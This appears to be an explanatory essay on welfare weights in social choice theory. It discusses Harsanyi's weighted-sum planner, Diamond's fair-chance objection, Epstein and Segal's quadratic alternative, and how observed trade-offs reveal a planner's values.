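A weight determines how much a gain counts, not how much anyone ends up with. A planner with equal weights who repeatedly chooses between a₁ and an option worth 0.45 each to persons 2 and 3 will favor person 1 every time, because a₁ has a total gain of 1 and the other option has a total of 0.9.

A weighted sum also does not respond to inequality in utility. With equal weights, utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are as good as 0.5 and 0.5, and utilities of 1, 1 and 0 are better than 0.6 for everyone. Harsanyi also defended the equally weighted sum by imagining an observer with an equal chance of taking anyone's place. Our planner's weights of 2, 1 and 1 would give this observer chances of 50%, 25% and 25% of taking each person's place. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that equal chances treat people equally beforehand but do not rule out extreme inequality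 afterwards. Maximin does protect people from extreme deprivation.

The same sum can favour equal incomes. If two people share $100 and each one's utility is the square root of their income, giving everything to one person yields a total of 10, a 90–10 split yields about 12.6, and an equal split yields about 14.1. The planner has no objection to inequality in utility, but prefers the equal split because a dollar adds more utility when it goes to the poorer person.

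The result changes if people differ in how much they benefit from money. Suppose a disability halves person 1's utility at every income, and the observer can compare the two people's utilities.

| Person 1's weight relative to person 2's | Best incomes for persons 1 and 2 | Their utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 and $80 | 2.2 and 8.9 |
| 2 | $50 and $50 | 3.5 and 7.1 |
| 4 | $80 and $20 | 4.5 and 4.5 |

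With equal weights, the disabled person gets less money and much less utility, and anyone who treats equal weights as the test of fairness has to defend that outcome. The disabled person needs a weight of 2 for incomes to be equal and 4 for utilities to be equal.

A weighted sum can also favour equal well-being, as the square-root example showed. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress that, under Harsanyi's theorem, the planner's attitude to inequality then depends on people's attitudes to risk. The planner prefers equal well-being only because people are averse to risks to their own well-being, so this preference isn't evidence of a separate concern for equality.

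### Diamond's objection

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's planner ignores fair chances. The planner in the running example is indifferent between choosing a₂ for certain, which gives person 3 no chance, and flipping a coin between a₂ and a₃, which gives persons 2 and 3 an expected utility of 0.5 each.

*Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2023) describes one donated kidney and two patients with equal need who have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should hold a lottery, to give each patient what Diamond called a "fair shake". After a ship sank in 1841, a sailor named Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and the judge at his trial likewise held that the crew should have drawn lots. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal 1992) recounts the case and notes that the judge also valued lots as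 a guard against partiality.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for society must follow, if anything, "higher standards of rationality" than they do in private, and so cannot drop the independence axiom. Sen answered that he did not believe the axiom was such a standard. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), which reports the exchange, adds that under Harsanyi's premises, society cannot be more cautious about risk than its members are, which is odd if society is held to a higher standard.

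Harsanyi also argued, according to Segal's *Randomization and Fairness*, that a lottery doesn't make the allocation any more equal, since one person still gets everything and the other nothing. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) extends the argument to a case where flipping the coin destroys the kidney with probability c. A planner with fixed weights would not accept any c above zero. Someone who agrees that no such risk is acceptable values the coin only as a way to break ties, or perhaps to prevent bias.

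### Epstein and Segal's alternative

Epstein and Segal keep the Pareto condition and the vNM axioms for individuals, but replace the planner's independence axiom with two others. If the planner is indifferent between p and q, then a 30–70 lottery over them must be as good as a 70–30 one. And if some people prefer p while others prefer q, an even lottery must be strictly better than either. Given continuity, social welfare must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. In one symmetric example, the value of an option is

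T² − kQ,

where T is the sum of expected utilities, Q is the sum of their squares, and k is a number between 0 and 1. For a given total, Q is lower when expected utilities are more equal. If k is 0, the planner is an ordinary utilitarian.

Person 1 gets nothing from a₂ or a₃, so only persons 2 and 3 matter. When k = ½, the value of a₂ is 1 − ½ × 1 = 0.5, and the value of the coin flip is 1 − ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.75. If the flip destroys the benefit with probability c, its value is 0.75 × (1 − c)², which stays above 0.5 until c reaches about 18%. An observer could measure how much a planner cares about fair chances by finding the largest c the planner accepts. The planner with k = ½ has no fixed welfare weights, because a small gain to person 3 counts twice as much as one to person 2 near a₂, but the two count equally at the coin flip.

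An obvious worry is that such a planner would never stop flipping. If the coin favours person 2, persons 2 and 3 are back where they started, and another flip looks better than handing over the prize. Epstein and Segal answer that person 3 has already had a fair chance. Their planner judges each option after the flip together with the result that might have happened but didn't:

| After the coin favours person 2 | Overall chances of persons 2 and 3 | Value |
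|---|---|---|
| Give the benefit to person 2 | 50% and 50% | 0.75 |
| Flip again | 25% and 75% | 0.69 |
| Give the benefit to person 3 | 0% and 100% | 0.50 |

The planner keeps to the result of the first flip. An observer who arrived after the flip would see a firm preference for person 2 and might infer that person 2 has a higher weight, even though the planner treated both people alike.

Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature", which distributes talents and illnesses. Epstein and Segal give a similar answer. If everyone had an equal chance of good genes before birth, then birth was already a fair lottery, and society need not reshuffle the results. They add that utilitarians would be indifferent to a random reshuffle, which seems worse. Their answer works, but it depends on when we start counting chances, which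 their model doesn't specify. Someone who doesn't accept birth as a fair lottery will still want an official one.

John Broome proposed keeping the weighted sum and describing outcomes more fully. Suppose losing without having had a chance is 0.1 worse for person 3 than losing a fair draw. Then a₂ by decree has a social value of 0.9 and the coin flip has a value of 1. The observer must then treat a₂ by decree and a₂ by lot as different alternatives. Bradley and Stefánsson think this reply is partly right, but argue that it doesn't settle how to redescribe outcomes, or whether anyone can do so without contradiction. They prefer a theory in which a half chance of a kidney can be worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney. That theory explains the preference for the lottery, but without the expected utilities on which welfare weights depend.

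### From weights to values

Even a stable, precisely estimated weight may have several explanations. An observer who finds that person 1 counts double could check each one.

| Possible reason for the weight of 2 | What to check |
|---|---|
| Person 1 needs more help | Whether the weight passes to anyone in the same need |
| Person 1 deserves more | Whether it changes with what person 1 has done |
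| Person 1 has bargaining power | Whether it falls when person 1 loses votes or allies |
| The observer's scale | Whether weights are equal on another defensible scale |
| The planner's error | Whether the planner changes course when told the facts |

The case for reading weights as values rests on an analogy Harsanyi drew with probability. We can infer how likely someone thinks rain is from the bets they accept, even if they have never put a number on it. Similarly, a planner who repeatedly chooses a gain of one unit for person 1 over a gain of 1.9 units for person 2 gives person 1 priority, whatever the planner says about equality. These choices are better evidence of the planner's values than a mission statement because the planner gives up larger gains to make them.

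But the analogy supports only Harsanyi's "as if" conclusion, which on Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's account would hold even if comparisons of people's well-being made no sense. A weight of 2 therefore doesn't show that the planner believes anything about how much person 1 benefits. According to the abstract of Harsanyi's 1955 article, whether weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgements depends on how much we know about the individuals. If we know that person 1 has 10 units of welfare at stake and the others 5 each, the ratio of 2 to 1 can follow from the facts plus equal concern for welfare. Without that knowledge, the planner has to make a value judgement.

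Börgers and Choo are even stricter. They consider the ethical appeal of their axioms irrelevant because their approach is descriptive. The axioms only have to describe real social decisions, and they leave open whether the axioms do. Passing all three of their tests does not by itself show that a planner believes in equal treatment, or that equal treatment on the 0–1 scale is right.

The gap between weights and values is wider for institutions, because an institution's weights may not reflect anyone's values. For example, three legislators can each want equal weights for everyone except their own constituents, and trade votes until the law has weights that none of them would defend.

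Showing people the trade-offs they have been making can help an observer judge whether the recovered weights reflect a commitment or an oversight. Suppose a council learns that its housing rules count a tenant's gain for half as much as an owner's. If it changes the rules, the old weights were probably an oversight. If it defends them, and applies the same reasons when they favour tenants, the weights reflect a commitment that residents can hold it to. Residents can still argue that the commitment is unfair, but to do so they need to examine the council's reasons as well as its choices.
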